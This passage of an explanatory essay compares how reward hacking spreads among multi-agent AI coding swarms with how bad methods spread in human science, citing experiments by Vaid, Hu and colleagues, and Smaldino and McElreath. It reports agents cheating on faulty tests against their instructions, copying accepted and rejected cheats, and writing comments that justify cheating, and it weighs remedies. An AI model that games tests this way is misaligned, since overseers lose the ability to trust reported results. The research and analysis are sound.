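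The objectors wrote to their peers, posted warnings on the board, filed bug reports and proposed repairs. One stopped work in protest, and another demanded that the organizers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. None of this stopped the cheating from spreading. The bug reports went to a channel that nobody monitored during the run, and agents had no way to dispute an accepted solution, remove it from the library or penalize whoever had submitted it.

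The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, though the proportions may vary from run to run. At least one agent that objected suspected that the problems were a test of its alignment, so fewer agents might object in ordinary work.

### Accepted and rejected cheats

In the swarm, agents saw cheats and competed for problems at the same time, so the case study can't show which mattered more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied the effect of seeing a cheat in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Vaid preregistered each experiment's design, sample size, main outcome and predictions, which keeps a researcher from choosing the most striking measure afterwards. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

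Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the test. The instructions forbade agents to get around the tests, so an agent whose program passed the wrong test had almost certainly cheated.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents that were given this sentence but worked alone, 30 cheated. Of 68 team members that had an empty record and weren't given the sentence, four cheated. So the first cheats came from a description of the selection rule, before there were any teammates' submissions to copy.

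Once cheats appeared in the record as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw one cheated as well, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat only partly discouraged other agents from cheating. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels, they copied it most often when it was labeled "accepted", but most also copied it when it was labeled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated.

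An accepted cheat may encourage cheating by suggesting that nobody enforces the rule, or by showing how to pass. The effect of the label supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second. Vaid also measured, in the small open model Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern of activity that appears when someone tells it that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat produced 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this result adds little support for the first explanation.

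Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the wrong test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite ranking with older models and a different kind of cheat, so a model that resists one kind of cheat may not resist another. After five examples from an agent whose training had taught it to cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 74% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.2%.

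Vaid's task also leaves honest agents no way to pass. In most real work, honest agents can pass, and their solutions compete with the cheats for other agents' attention.

### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

To test how far cheating would spread from one agent, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Among the remaining 191, the share that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

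Copying doesn't explain all of this cheating. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, who made up at most 3% of the other agents, so most of the cheats in that first round must have had another source. One source may have been seeing teammates fail. In a separate experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail cheated 14% of the time, even though they had no cheat to copy, while agents with an empty record never cheated. The spread also depended on the task, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

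Hu and colleagues worked out when cheats should spread along a chain in which each agent reads a few accepted solutions by its predecessor. As long as cheats are rare, their share among accepted solutions is multiplied at each step by

R = k × θ / u

Here k is the number of solutions an agent reads, θ is the chance that it cheats after seeing one cheat among them, and u is the chance that its own work passes if it has seen no cheats. Suppose agents read five solutions and θ is 4%. If they pass half of the tasks unaided, R is 5 × 0.04 / 0.5, or 0.4, and cheats die out. If they pass only a tenth, R is 2 and cheats multiply, because there are few genuine solutions to displace them.

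The experiments fit this pattern. On the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted the cheats. On hard tasks, cheats spread among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents long after the original cheater had left. Hu and colleagues estimated R for these agents at 3.4 (95% interval 1.4 to 6.3) when the cheats came with comments justifying them. Without such comments, R was below 1. This is a particular concern for research groups, which work on problems where genuine solutions are scarce.

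### How honest laboratories can end up with bad methods

Human science has selection rules too, and the number of publications is an important one. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) uses a simulation to show how such a rule can degrade research even if every scientist is honest.

The model has 100 laboratories that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power W, the chance that it detects a true effect, and an effort e between 1 and 100. Effort prevents false positives, findings of effects that don't exist:

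false positive rate = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

But careful work takes time, so in each period a laboratory starts a new study with probability 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e. The following table applies these formulas to three laboratories with a power of 0.8 over 1,000 periods.

| Effort | False positive rate | Studies | True effects found | False effects found | Share of findings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
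| 75 | 5% | 625 | 50 | 28 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 765 | 61 | 138 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 1,000 | 80 | 600 | 88% |

Because journals in the model publish new positive findings but not new negative ones, the least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as much as the most careful one. It also discovers more true effects, but readers can't tell those from the 600 false ones.

Laboratories occasionally close, and a successful one then founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods with small random changes. Laboratories that happen to put in less effort publish more and pass on their methods more often, so effort falls from generation to generation without anyone deciding to be careless.

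Smaldino and McElreath expected that replication, in which laboratories repeat earlier studies, might prevent this. They set the penalty for a failed replication at 100 times what the original laboratory had gained from the finding. When half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. Some careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and these were the most successful of all.

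The evidence from real science is less direct. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of research in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it did not improve over the period, although methodologists had called for larger studies since 1962. This fits the model, but misunderstanding or lack of money could also explain it. Smaldino and McElreath also acknowledge that many careers depend on more than the number of papers.

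The model contained a coding error that kept laboratories from acting on their own inclination to replicate. *Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how an independent programmer rebuilt the model from its written description and got a different result in one of the simulations. In the corrected version, nearly all studies become replications for a while, because careless replications are easy to publish, and then careless new research takes over. The conclusion still held, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) published a correction seven years after the original paper.

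### How false claims become accepted facts

Scientists usually accept a claim only after several studies, which should filter out individual mistakes. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens to this filter if negative results go unpublished. Readers in the model update their belief in a claim after each published study but don't know how many studies went unpublished.

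Suppose a study has a 5% chance of supporting a false claim and an 80% chance of supporting a true one. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16. A negative result divides them by 0.95/0.20, or 4.75. A hundred studies of a false claim will produce about five positive results and 95 negative ones, which together refute it decisively. But if only five of the negative results are published, readers see five of each. Readers who start at even odds then end up at (16/4.75)⁵, or about 430 to 1, in favour of the false claim.

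With these numbers, belief in a false claim tends to grow if journals publish less than about 9% of negative results. The share needed to prevent this rises as studies become less reliable. Demanding stronger evidence before accepting a claim doesn't solve the problem, because if the average published study favors the false claim, more studies only make readers more certain of it.

The actual share can be close to this level. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive studies were published as positive. Only 3 of 24 negative studies were published as negative, and another 5 were published as if they were positive.

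Bad methods make the problem worse. If studies of false claims support them 25% of the time but readers assume 5%, some of those claims become accepted as fact even if every result is published. The careless laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model would have this effect.

DeepMind's library resembled an extreme case of publication bias, since it contained only accepted solutions. The society of 936 agents published most of its negative results, as Nissen and colleagues recommend. Readers can learn what doesn't work from a complete record of failures, but Vaid's experiments show that they can also learn how to cheat from the rejected cheats in it, so publishing the record can spread cheating.

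### Speed, copying loss and correction

A bad method took over DeepMind's problem set in 27 minutes, while weak statistical methods have persisted in human science for decades. One benefit of slow diffusion is that critics have time to respond before a bad method reaches everyone. Objectors in the swarm responded during the run, but the problems were gone before anybody with authority read their reports.

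Copying loss did little to stop bad methods from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the idea survived without anyone pasting the text. Among people, copying loss may even favour bad methods, because they can be easier to copy than good ones. Running a smaller study takes no special skill, whereas building a laser required know-how that papers left out.

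Handing over to a fresh agent did more to stop the habit. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Periodic restarts, which helped stalled teams improve, might therefore also interrupt the spread of cheating, but they would not help if the one solution the new agents inherit is a cheat.

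Nissen and colleagues point out that a false fact in science eventually conflicts with other facts, and that researchers earn credit for resolving the conflict. But a false solution to one of 71 unrelated problems may never conflict with anything. Science also corrects itself because surprising negative results are easier to publish. In their model, false claims are accepted less often if journals become more willing to publish negative results as confidence in a claim rises.

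### Whether this is cumulative culture

The swarm's last 27 minutes were not cumulative culture by Mesoudi and Thornton's criteria. Agents changed their behaviour and learned the change from others, but the criteria also require performance to improve. The number of accepted solutions rose from 37 to 71, while the number of problems that the agents had really solved stayed at 37. Even if we count the score as performance, the accounts describe the diffusion of one discovery, not a series of improvements.

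The objection is weaker in other cases. In Hu and colleagues' chains, the comments that justified cheating became more common and more persuasive over six steps, as rated by another AI model. Cheating also spread more from the examples at the end of one chain than from the originals. After seeing ten examples, agents running Qwen3-235B cheated in 87% of submissions with the later examples and 16% with the originals. Some of that difference may be due to the models that wrote the examples, since a small model wrote the originals and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the later ones. Smaldino and McElreath's laboratories show the pattern more clearly, because each generation inherits methods that produce more papers and improves on them, while the findings become less reliable.

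These groups accumulate improvements in the score while getting worse at the task. Score gains and real gains accumulate through the same channel and produce the same rising curve, so a definition that excludes the first kind doesn't help anyone detect it, and only a check that doesn't rely on the score can.

### Remedies

Vaid's most effective remedy was a warning from an honest agent in the team's chat, provided it came early. The table lists the remedies researchers have tried on agents.

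| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Warnings about an unlabelled cheat | 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 with one and 2 with two |
| Warning about a cheat already marked as accepted | 82% still cheated |
| Note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | Cheating fell from 96% to 68% |
| Note that the test was faulty | Cheating fell from 86% to 44% (gpt-4.1) and from 95% to 81% (gpt-5.6-luna) |
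| Review by the agent itself | Less cheating, but most models still cheated |
| Separate AI reviewer that blocks submissions | Far fewer cheats got through, but reviewers also rejected genuine solutions |
| Genuine solutions added to the shared examples | Cheats faded once these made up about half of the candidate solutions |

Vaid suggests that the objections in DeepMind's swarm failed because they came after the grader had already accepted the cheats. A warning sent as a chat message had an effect, but one left as a note in the shared record had almost none. Reviewers in Hu and colleagues' tests generally let more cheats through when they could see that the grader had passed them, so a reviewer should probably judge the work without knowing its score.

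DeepMind's researchers don't think repairing the grader would be enough, because agents can look for new flaws faster than people can fix them. Repairs did keep EinsteinArena's verifiers usable, but people were watching there. The researchers propose giving agents ways to dispute solutions and impose graduated penalties, and letting people audit the channels. They also argue against cutting off communication, because the objectors found the cheats through the same library that spread them. Nobody has tested whether such institutions would have stopped the swarm.

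Other proposals are also untested in this setting. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Gusev and Bernal Neira advise groups to verify every result as strongly as the field allows. Mathematical claims would get a formal proof, numerical ones a rerun or independent calculation, and all results a review by a fresh agent. Reading or running the code exposed serious flaws in the society of 936 agents. But Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught the error in the laboratory model, which was found only because somebody rebuilt the whole program.

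For human science, much of the evidence on remedies comes from models. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) finds that replication can act as a ratchet that gradually separates true hypotheses from false ones, but that whatever makes the first studies unreliable also affects the replications. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) uses a later version of the laboratory model and finds that open science and changes to how funders award grants can slow the decline.

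It is also unclear what a group of agents should do with a cheat it has caught. Later agents may copy the code if it stays in the record, but they may rediscover the flaw if the record keeps nothing. The group could omit the code and record only that the attempt failed and why, but Vaid leaves open whether removing rejected cheats would stop their spread.
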